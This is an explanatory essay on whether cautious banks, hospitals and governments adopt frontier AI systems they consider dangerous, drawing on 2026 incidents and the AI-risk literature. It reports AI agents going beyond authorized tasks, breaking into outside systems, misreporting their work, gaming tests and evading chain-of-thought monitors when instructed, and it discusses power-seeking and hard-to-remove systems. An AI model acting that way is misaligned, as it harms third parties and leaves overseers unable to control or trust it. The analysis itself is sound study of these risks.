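# Would cautious firms and governments adopt a frontier AI system they think dangerous, or wait for a safer one?

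## What the question asks

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these systems, and banks, hospitals, ministries and armies buy and use them. Some of these buyers (or adopters) believe the systems are dangerous, and there are two main views about what they will do. One is that they will stay away, so a developer with a dangerous product will lose sales until it makes a safer one. The other is that they will buy anyway, because their competitors will and because much of the damage would fall on others. Most published models of AI races are about developers, whose reasons for hurrying don't necessarily apply to buyers such as hospitals.

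Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to prepare loan files and match payments to invoices. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A developer offers the bank a more capable agent, but has reported that in its own tests the new agent sometimes did things it had no permission to do and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

The example closely resembles a real case. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Buyers might well have wanted it anyway. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that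 it had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the work was complete. These traits are hard to separate, because an agent that keeps going when something blocks it finishes more work, but some of those blocks are deliberate restrictions.

OpenAI took that decision out of buyers' hands. The bank in the example still has to make it, and it has five choices:

1. Adopt now, and give the agent all the access it needs to do what its maker advertises.
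2. Adopt with restrictions, which means limits on the agent's access, permissions, running time or tasks. The bank might let it read loan files and draft letters while a clerk releases every payment.
3. Buy a rival now from another developer, perhaps giving up some capability.
4. Wait for a safer rival: a system of comparable use with a lower risk of harm, either from another developer or as a later version of the same product. The bank keeps its old agent in the meantime.
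5. Refuse altogether, with no condition that would change its mind.

Evidence about buyers does not always show whether they are waiting, refusing or adopting with restrictions. A bank that is waiting and a bank that has refused look the same from outside until a safer product arrives and one of them buys it. A yes-or-no question about adoption groups a bank whose agent drafts letters with a bank whose agent moves money. Restrictions can also come from the seller. When OpenAI announced the earlier model GPT-6 Astra, it kept the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), so an ordinary customer could not have bought the unrestricted version.

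### Who would suffer

"Dangerous" covers at least three different things, depending on who gets hurt.

The system may harm the buyer itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists problems the company tests for in workplace settings, such as unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls. If the bank's agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a year of records, the bank bears most of the loss, so it has strong reason to consider the risk beforehand.

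The damage may instead fall on identifiable third parties, people or organisations that could in principle complain or sue. Nearly all the incidents that made AI agents notorious in 2026 were of this sort. In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that another model, which OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, also played a key role.

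A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had gained unauthorized access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal holds aggregated figures, not individual medical histories, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angry partly about the delay. Cyprus Mail reported that the breach happened in June and that OpenAI notified the government on 10 September. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

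Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed external systems, according to the same report, so the bank's third choice, a rival's product, would not necessarily be safer. Carlson's article for lawyers, *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026), describes two further harms, in which an agent accessed a research organisation's nonpublic data and an agent altered a third party's database. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

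These incidents are good evidence that capable agents will sometimes push past barriers in pursuit of a task, but much weaker evidence about how often this would happen inside a bank that had bought the product with its safeguards on. Carlson places the incidents in the developers' own training or evaluation, not in a customer's office. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without their usual safety guardrails, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company believes, from retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the incident. A buyer may discount this because OpenAI is judging its own product after the event, but it is still fair to distinguish those conditions from a customer's.

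A firm can also be harmed as a third party by an AI system it never bought. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, December 2026) described an autonomous agent that targeted credentials for the Amazon cloud services of Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity blocked the attack, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. Refusing to adopt an agent prevents a bank from being harmed by its own agent, but it can still be harmed by agents that others run.

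Finally, the harm may extend to everyone. Developers have warned that people could use AI systems to create biological weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, and that the systems may become too sophisticated for people to control. OpenAI rates its models against dangers of this size under its Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, was the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model at this level can, with suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack through them, even in well-defended systems, without human direction.

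If a hospital buys a model capable of attacking a power grid and uses it to schedule operations, the purchase barely changes the danger to the world. It adds a little to the developer's revenue and perhaps to the pace of development. So even a hospital board that takes the danger seriously may find that the danger has little bearing on whether to buy. Harm is external when it falls on people other than the buyer and the buyer does not pay for it. Harm to everyone is nearly all external. Whether harm to a named third party is external depends on whether the victim can make the buyer pay.

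### What caution recommends

Economists call a person or firm risk-averse if it prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result. Suppose that the bank's old agent earns it $10 million a year for certain. The new one earns $20 million with a probability of 90 percent, and with a probability of 10 percent it does something terrible that leaves the bank $80 million down. The average result of the new agent is

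0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 18 − 8 = $10 million,

the same as the old one. A bank that cares only about averages has no preference between them. A risk-averse bank keeps the old agent, and would keep it even if it earned somewhat less, say $7 million, because it will give up some income to be rid of the one-in-ten disaster.

Restrictions can reduce the possible loss, though they also reduce the possible gain. If the bank adopts the new agent but keeps it away from payments, the good result falls to $12 million and the bad one to a loss of $8 million. The average is still $10 million (10.8 − 0.8), and the worst case is a tenth of what it was. A risk-averse bank would prefer this to adopting without limits, though on these figures it would still prefer the old agent to either.

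All of this assumes that staying out is safe. If staying out is the gamble instead, an equally risk-averse bank can make the opposite choice. In this case the new agent, suitably restricted, earns a steady $10 million. If the bank stays out, there is a 90% chance that its competitors' agents disappoint and it is $20 million better off for not having adopted. There is a 10% chance that the agents work, the competitors cut their prices, and the bank loses business worth $80 million. The averages are equal, as before, but the bank now adopts because it is risk-averse. The same reasoning applies to an army, though its competitor is a hostile state and its loss is not in dollars.

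Caution is therefore a reason to wait only if waiting is less risky than adopting the system, which varies from one buyer to another. Both choices carry some risk, so the answer depends on which has the worse possible outcome and how likely that outcome is.

The gamble also shows that a bank's risk aversion about its own money gives it no reason for caution when others bear the loss. In the first version, the old agent earns a certain $10 million. If the new agent's $80 million loss falls on strangers who cannot recover it, the bank earns $20 million from the new agent whatever happens, so even a very risk-averse board would adopt it. If the strangers' loss rises to $300 million, the average result for everyone taken together is 20 − 0.1 × 300, or minus $10 million, but the bank still earns $20 million. The board might hold back anyway out of concern for the strangers or for the bank's reputation.

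### Known and uncertain hazards

The bank in the example knew that the chance of disaster was 10 percent, but real buyers of AI systems don't know the chance. A hazard is known here if the buyer can say roughly how likely and how large the harm is, and uncertain otherwise. If the probability of disaster is p, the new agent earns 20 − 100p million dollars on average. At 1 percent, that is $19 million, nearly double what the old agent earns. At 30 percent, it is a loss of $10 million. A buyer who knows only that p lies somewhere between the two cannot tell whether the new agent would be much more profitable than the old one or lose money, and many people dislike that uncertainty more than a known risk. Waiting is also most useful when the hazard is uncertain, provided that the uncertainty will shrink in the meantime.

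Waiting sometimes does reduce a buyer's uncertainty. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and wrote that it now believed the model met the threshold. A buyer who waited those 25 days learned more about what Astra can do, but a capability rating doesn't measure how often Astra would exceed its permissions when deployed in a bank. The evidence on misbehaviour was rather encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra had the more alarming capability rating. A bank worried about its payments and a citizen worried about cyberwar could therefore reasonably rank the two models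 in opposite orders.

One weakness in that evidence, which OpenAI also reported, is that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Developers watch for trouble partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This doesn't mean that it does so unprompted, but worse monitoring makes any danger harder to assess.

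The public record of past incidents doesn't help buyers much either. By 30 October, Manifold Security, which sells AI security and so has an interest in the subject, had counted 59 publicly reported cases of agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12 percent of the cases, about seven, included the exact model and version. A bank considering a particular version can therefore seldom find out whether that version has taken such actions before.

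GPT-6.2 Astra is a fair test of how much adopters gain by waiting. OpenAI released it on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the scrapped model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. The new model cost developers 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra and had tighter default limits on high-risk cyber requests. It also had more dangerous capabilities. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, against 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places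 GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI also rated it High for its ability to contribute to improving AI systems.

The evidence on behaviour is less clear. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi infers from the similar scores that alignment got worse, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. That inference is plausible, but the scores alone cannot establish it. A bank that had waited since September could now buy an agent that OpenAI was willing to sell, as it had not been with GPT-6.1. But the bank had no good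 evidence that this agent was safer than the GPT-6 Astra it could have bought at the start, and OpenAI's own tests found the new agent somewhat less honest in its reports, which is what a bank would care about most.

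## The view that dangerous systems will not find cautious buyers

On this view, cautious buyers will avoid a dangerous AI system because it is also an unreliable product, and a firm that uses one suffers much of the harm when it fails. Since several developers sell comparable systems, worried buyers will switch to a safer one, and the other developers will have to improve theirs or lose sales.

This view follows the usual economic account of product safety, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out before explaining why it might fail for AI. If customers know how safe each product is and prefer safer ones, they refuse the dangerous product or pay less for it. Its maker also loses reputation and risks lawsuits and regulation. The paper, whose three authors all worked at OpenAI at the time, is mainly about what developers would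 do, but it counts private companies and public institutions among the customers, so the account applies directly to a bank or a ministry. It also implies that a dangerous system may keep its buyers at a lower price, so it is too strong to say that such a system will not sell.

### Danger as a defect

The case for treating danger as a defect is strongest with agents. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped in September 2026, went beyond its authorized tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done. A bank would object to both faults even if its board had never considered AI safety, and it would pay less for an agent it couldn't trust to handle payments.

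The case is much weaker when the danger comes from what a system can do on request. A model that finds unknown security holes when asked, and otherwise behaves perfectly, is useful to a firm that wants to check its own software. The same model is dangerous in the hands of a thief, but it does what the firm wants. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has given some of the main arguments for optimism, left this kind of danger out. According to a note in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), an interview by the research group AI Impacts, he was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own.

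Some unwanted behaviour also looks like skill. Shah, who now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave an example in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025. An AI system with a programming task might write easy tests and then code that passes them, so the customer sees a program that passes its tests. Shah described a Google DeepMind method for training this habit out, in which an overseer rewards each step on its own apparent merits, whatever the final result. He acknowledged that the method also suppresses some brilliant solutions, because they look much the same to the overseer as clever cheats. He guessed that with current models it would improve performance overall but require much more human input, though he called this speculation. If he is right, buyers can have both safety and quality for now, but otherwise they have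 to give up some of one to get more of the other.

### Who suffers when it fails

In 2019 Shah argued that self-interest would restrain the people in charge of powerful AI. Asya Bergal, one of his interviewers at AI Impacts, asked whether competition would push people to make more powerful AI despite safety failures. He thought this "somewhat untrue", and compared AI with nuclear weapons. A country can use a nuclear weapon on an enemy without being hurt by the explosion, which is a reason to want one first, but an AI system that escapes control also harms the country that deployed it. Even if the United States and China both believed that the first to build human-level AI would win everything, he expected them to take significantly fewer risks, because extinction is worse than losing.

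Shah was talking about whoever develops and deploys the most powerful systems. Among buyers, his argument applies best to one whose own use could cause the disaster, such as an army that hands an AI system control of its weapons. It gives a hospital much less reason to hold back, since the hospital's refusal to buy would hardly change the odds of disaster.

A commenter on Bergal's post about the interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, made a similar objection about countries. Even if we count only people now alive, China and India would suffer less than half of the harm from a global catastrophe, and most countries less than 1 percent. A bank's share would be smaller still. Shah agreed that such actors would pay far less attention to the risk than they should, and said this was why he worked on it, but he denied that it made the risk high in absolute terms. His rough estimate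 was 10 percent if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing more about it, and he thought it should be below 1 percent from an altruistic point of view.

With smaller failures, the bank's choice depends on how much of the damage it bears. Suppose that the dangerous agent earns the bank $20 million a year, with a 10 percent chance of a failure that does $50 million of damage in total. A safer rival, with no such risk, earns $18 million. If the bank bears a share s of the damage, the dangerous agent costs it, on average,

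0.1 × 50 × s = 5s million dollars a year.

The bank prefers the rival if it bears more than 40 percent of the damage (5s > 2). A risk-averse bank would switch at a somewhat lower share. But a bank that bore all of the damage and cared only about average outcomes would still return to the dangerous agent if the seller cut its price by more than $3 million.

Shah's own example of people noticing a problem with AI is unfairness, where people other than the buyers bore much of the harm. He told AI Impacts that a great deal of research on fairness followed once people saw that AI systems were often unfair. But he conceded that "we didn't stop deploying AI systems because of fairness concerns", and thought this was the right decision because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. An example from Askell and colleagues helps to explain why buyers could continue. A biased tool for assessing defendants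 before trial is more likely to harm the accused than the people who bought it. The fairness case is therefore some evidence that researchers respond to visible problems, but the buyers did not wait for the research.

### Telling which system is safer

A buyer can choose the safer system only if they know which one it is. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can't evaluate aviation software for themselves, and expect the same difficulty with complex AI models. Customers could instead wait to see which systems fail after release, but they and the public would be exposed in the meantime, and some failures may be irreversible.

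Published test scores are of limited help. Shah told Wiblin that he did not know what to make of a score like 10 out of 12 on a set of hacking challenges. He would rather have outside auditors review the examples and how the company graded them. He also thinks that a model's capabilities improve fairly smoothly from one version to the next, but that its tendency to misbehave can change a lot, because small changes late in training can have large effects. If so, a bank's good experience with one version is weak evidence about the next, which weakens the argument about reputation.

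Gaining that experience can also take a long time. Suppose that one agent has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure in a year at any one bank, and a rival has a 2 percent chance. A bank that tries the first agent for a year has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure, against 98 percent with the rival, so a year without one is very weak evidence that the bank has the safer agent. If 50 banks try the first agent for a year and share what they find, the chance that none of them sees a failure is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent, compared with about 36 percent for the rival.

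A gradual rollout can therefore expose a fault that a single buyer would probably miss, which is a good reply to the worry about hidden defects. It works only if the banks report their failures and use the same version for long enough. A year's experience with one version may be hard to get, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of GPT-6 Astra. The figures also assume that a failure at one bank doesn't make a failure at another more likely.

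### The race to the top

Anthropic and others conclude from this that if customers prefer safer systems, a developer that takes safety seriously will win business and its rivals will have to copy it, starting a "race to the top". But a developer has an interest in saying that its safety wins customers, since the claim is also advertising. Its customers might have come for the price or for better coding tools. Evidence from buyers about what they turned down and why would help test the claim.

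Shah, a senior safety researcher at one of the competing companies, has a more conditional version of the idea. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, in December 2025, he praised AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of developers' work against catastrophic risks. Shah said that if the scorecard were more robust and the companies accepted it as legitimate, they might compete for higher scores and advertise themselves as the safest. He was not sure that it was doing anything useful yet.

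Promises of future safety are a poor substitute for such ratings, because a developer can withdraw a promise after a bank has bought the product. Shah gave the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. The first version used "commit" freely, but the wording was weaker in later versions, and Wiblin added that the third mostly dropped the term "commitment". Shah approved of the weaker wording because the best safety measures change as research advances. Shah, who works for Google, also said he found its statements easier to trust than those of its competitors.

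Even a developer that wants to satisfy cautious customers may be slow to do so. According to Shah, one model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and speaking several languages, and a change made for safety can unexpectedly interfere with the others. A company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. Filters outside the model are much easier to change. A developer might quickly block a type of request that worries a bank, but fixing a model's tendency to exceed its permissions may have to wait for a new model.

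Competition between developers could also work against safety. Askell and colleagues argue that if being first is valuable, one developer may cut safety spending to go faster, giving the others a reason to do the same. They admit that being first may not be valuable. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and know more about customers and regulation, and some studies find that they often do better. So a developer that delays a product to make it safer may lose very little. A first mover gains more, however, if its customers find it expensive to switch.

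Having several suppliers helps a cautious buyer only if one of them is noticeably safer. OpenAI's main rivals have had similar incidents with their own agents. If every supplier's agent has the same fault, the bank can keep its old agent or go without one, but there is no safer rival it can reward with its business.

### Early failures and slow uptake

People who hold this view can accept that buyers may miss some faults in advance. They can argue that AI will spread slowly enough for those faults to show, and for engineers to correct them, before the stakes get too high.

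Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes this point by comparing AI with jet engines. Then Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a turbojet safe, but turbojets became "incredibly reliable and safe". In *Yann LeCun*, a TIME interview, he ridiculed the idea of building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people in it without testing it. Applied to buyers, the comparison suggests that no sensible airline would have bought such a plane.

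But LeCun also told TIME that airliners took decades of fine tuning to become very safe, and airlines flew them in the meantime. The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him accepting that mistakes with AI "may hurt some people", as cars and airplanes have, though he doesn't think such mistakes will wipe out humanity. So his comparison supports only the weaker claim that buyers refuse an untested machine but then buy one that is still fairly dangerous, which engineers improve partly by learning from its accidents.

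The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a different reason to expect delay. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, however great its effects. In slides of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products that companies build with it and from the spread of those products among users. A language model is an invention, for example, and a code editor that uses one is a product. He writes that there is a "big gap between models and products", and that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organisations and regulators limit its speed.

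On this account, committees and regulators slow a hospital's adoption of AI whether or not the hospital thinks AI is dangerous. This makes a quick and reckless purchase less likely, but it would also delay a safer system, so slow adoption alone gives developers no particular reason to make one. A hospital that is slow to let AI choose treatments might still quickly let it write letters or schedule operations, where an agent with too much access could do harm.

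The delay does give failures time to appear, which is important to Shah's argument. He told AI Impacts that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and that people would correct the cause instead of patching the symptom. This prediction assumed gradual progress. He put the chance of doom at 70 percent, perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. In 2025 he still expected to see many of the problems in advance, but he told Wiblin that success with current models was not much evidence about superhuman ones.

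A colleague, identified only as DF in Bergal's post, had a good objection to the part about correction. People might notice early that AI systems deceive them and then be wrong about whether they had fixed the problem, and "only one person has to be wrong and deploy". Shah replied that people are generally risk-averse, and that anyone able to deploy such a system answers to shareholders, governments, public opinion and their own staff. He did not think this ruled the scenario out. The objection matters more for safety than for sales, because a developer could lose most of its customers and still have one reckless buyer, who could cause a catastrophe if the system were dangerous enough.

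Regulation may be the strongest support for the view. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. Their argument is about producers, but buyers such as banks and hospitals are regulated too. According to Aalborg University's summary for a course on AI policy, Narayanan and Kapoor think existing institutions are sufficient to keep AI under human control. If they are right, cautious buyers may well wait. But much of their caution would then come from regulation, so we should expect less of it where regulation is weak.

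### The incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay 15 months before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and added a companion guide in September 2025. Shah's interview with Wiblin came seven months before the break-in. All three are therefore predictions that readers can compare with the incidents.

Shah had said it would change his mind if monitors inside a company caught an AI system planting a security weakness so that it could copy itself out. He would take this as important evidence of misalignment, though he was not sure it would ever happen. In the same interview, he said he thought training was more likely to produce a system that cheats to get a high score on a short task than one that pursues an ambitious goal over years. Agents that break into another company's systems could be either kind, depending on what they were trying to achieve.

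For buyers, the incidents fit the prediction that failures would appear early and be far less than catastrophic. The evidence on repair is weaker. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could refuse it, so the decision does not show that customers would have refused, although OpenAI may have expected complaints. The model it sold instead, in November, was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra.

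## The view that cautious buyers will adopt anyway

People who expect buyers to adopt dangerous systems can agree that nobody wants an obviously faulty one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the same point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He writes that if we couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people wouldn't be dying in crashes all the time, because they would stop flying. A house-cleaning robot that killed cats would be hard to sell. Carlsmith worries more about a system that does excellent work and passes its tests, but would seek power against its users' wishes in some situation the tests did not cover. Buyers would find such a system harder to turn down the better it performed.

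Carlsmith's analogy is a breed of chimpanzee cleverer than people. Scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies. The chimps don't care about being helpful, and would seize power if that got them more food. Carlsmith argues that there would still be strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine in a pandemic, and that politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to those that accepted it. He thinks the same could happen with AI even if people knew or strongly suspected the danger. "Science-fictiony risks" may seem less important when parents are dying of cancer and rival nations are gaining power.

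The main texts for this view are arguments and imagined histories, not studies of what buyers have done. They are mostly about catastrophes in which people lose control of the future, though much of the reasoning also applies to a bank choosing an AI agent. Carlsmith writes about developers and buyers together ("a lab, a company, a government"), and some of his points fit developers better. The texts describe five ways a cautious buyer could end up with a dangerous system.

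### Harm that falls on others

Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change. A company that burns coal gets the benefit and bears almost none of the damage, so it burns more than is good for society. A buyer of AI may be in the same position.

Suppose that 1,000 firms can each earn an extra $10 million a year from a dangerous system, and that each firm's use of it adds 0.01 percent to the chance of a catastrophe that year. The catastrophe would cost every firm $200 million, and the rest of the world far more. A firm that adopts the system raises its own average loss by

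0.0001 × $200 million = $20,000,

which is trivial next to $10 million. So each firm adopts, whatever the others do. If they all adopt and the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. That costs each firm $19 million on average, nearly twice what it earns from the system. Every firm would be better off if none of them adopted, but no firm can bring that about by holding back alone.

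Rohin Shah argues that leaders will be careful because an AI disaster would hurt them too. That argument is much weaker when one decision barely changes the odds of a disaster. Carlsmith accepts that a large enough disaster would hurt the people responsible, perhaps sooner than climate change hurts polluters. But he points out that people have often risked their lives for power, national strength, a cause or a scientific discovery.

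The comparison fits an army or a bank badly if its own system could seriously damage it. Law can also make a buyer pay for harm to others. If the harm falls entirely on others, the buyer has one less reason to refuse, but a hospital that expects little benefit from a system still has no reason to buy it.

### Rivals that adopt

Competition can give cautious buyers a reason to adopt an AI system they think dangerous. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. A firm that insisted on strict human oversight would then be at a disadvantage and might go out of business. Employing people also means complying with minimum wages and safety rules and paying payroll taxes, whereas the authors saw few equivalent costs for AI in January 2025.

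The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a similar story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Competing technology companies sell "management assistant" software that studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Firms that use it little begin to fall behind, so they automate too. In one version, governments demand detailed reports from the automated firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract these firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must relax theirs or lose importance. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, makes the same prediction in *What failure looks like*, where states that sharply slow AI adoption soon fall behind economically and militarily.

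Critch's title refers to processes that reach the same result no matter which party takes each step. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to drop out. If he is right about firms, a rule that binds every bank may be easier to keep than one bank's decision not to adopt the system.

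This pressure is weak for many buyers. A tax office has no competitor, and a public hospital does not usually close because another has a better scheduling agent. Banks compete, but those in one country mostly answer to the same regulator. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, thinks the structure of the market explains more than the choices of particular firms, including whether there are monopolies or unions and whether the industry has captured its regulator. Critch cites research finding that competition works differently across industries and that some have raced to the top on safety. Carlsmith agrees with Askell and colleagues that drug companies have avoided a race to the bottom.

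Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial reply by describing two motives for states to adopt AI that don't depend on a rival. AI may cost less than human officials in the long run, and, if the state can control it, it won't take bribes or build an independent power base. These are good reasons for a ministry to want AI but not to hurry, since waiting a year loses only a year of savings. Defence ministries have more reason to hurry because their rivals are other states.

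A buyer under pressure can also restrict a system instead of refusing it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that supervise AI closely to lose to their competitors, so competition may work against restrictions too. In the earlier example, the bank earned at most $12 million from its restricted agent, while a bank that used the agent without limits and had no accident earned $20 million. A restriction that costs so much may not last. But if a clerk checked only the largest payments, the bank might keep most of the gain and avoid the worst losses. A competitor with no clerk would then have only a small advantage.

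Carlsmith's account of a race, in which each party takes more risk because the others have, is mainly about developers. Buyers have less reason to fear falling behind, because they can catch up by buying the latest version, while a developer has to do the missing research. A bank will still fear being late if early adopters gain something it can't buy afterwards, such as customers who seldom change banks.

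### The least cautious buyer

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that reckless adoption can spread even if no cautious firm ever changes its mind. He applies three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three, because firms will customise them differently and copy those that work best.

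Part of the variation among AI agents comes from their buyers. Hendrycks imagines that most firms tell their agents not to break the law, while a less responsible firm tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable, so its owner tends to do better and expand while stricter firms fall behind.

The more buyers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is reckless or wrong. Suppose that 20 banks examine a dangerous agent, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one bank adopts it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If they all rely on the same report from the developer, they will probably be right or wrong together, so the chance is closer to 10 percent, but all 20 adopt the agent if the report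 is wrong.

A reckless bank puts pressure on its competitors to follow only if it prospers. With a 10 percent chance of a serious failure each year, it has a 59 percent chance of going five years without one (0.9⁵). Its competitors would probably watch it gain customers for years before they saw anything go wrong, and some might not be able to wait that long. If the failure then ruins the bank, the cautious banks still in business benefit, but the reckless bank can carry on if the failure mainly harms strangers.

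*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from history that reckless companies can still succeed. Its main examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, both of which are still giants of their industries. These cases show that a company can survive being caught, but two survivors don't show how often reckless companies fail. Both are also manufacturers, in industries that are very hard for new competitors to enter.

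Caution can attract customers too. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. But according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts. This is weak evidence about how banks and ministries would choose, since a person can switch apps in a minute and may do it to make a point.

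Carlsmith has another reason to doubt that reckless organisations will gain an advantage. Responsible ones often have more money and better staff, which may make up for the disadvantages of being cautious. He was thinking of developers of powerful systems, but large banks probably also have better lawyers and security engineers than small ones, and more to lose.

### Small steps

A firm may hand control to a dangerous system gradually, without ever making one decision about whether to trust it. Hendrycks describes how this could happen in a story he labels fictional and speculative. At first, people check the system's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, the firm stops checking to save money. If the system has written advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, the firm then lets it design a whole campaign based on what worked before. For such open-ended tasks,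 the firm may also give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

Each step looks safe because the previous one went well. But a year of writing good advertisements is poor evidence of how a system would behave with access to a bank account, where a mistake costs more and a dishonest system has more to gain.

Meanwhile, going back to human workers becomes harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people for work that AI will soon do, so fewer people will be able to take over again. Suppose the bank finds that its agent loses it $2 million a year on average, counting the failures. If it finds this out in the first year, it can return to using clerks for $1 million, and it does. If it finds out five years later, the clerks have left and returning would cost $30 million, which would take 15 years to recover. The bank may well then keep an agent that it would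 never have bought had it known about the losses.

Hendrycks adds that this favours systems that are hard to remove. A system that is part of a firm's daily operations is more likely to survive than one the firm can easily switch off. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the extreme case, in which society has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He said that society then has no other options, and that almost all of those doing the work would oppose a reversal.

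A buyer can prepare for this. The bank could decide in advance which tasks the agent will never do, keep some clerks in practice, and rehearse working for a week without it. These steps cost money, but a regulator could require them of every bank. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that such restrictions will work for a while, until the systems become too complex for people to judge. He has in mind a much more automated world than ours. A clerk can still check an invoice, so restrictions can still help a bank buying today, though his argument is a reason to keep reviewing them.

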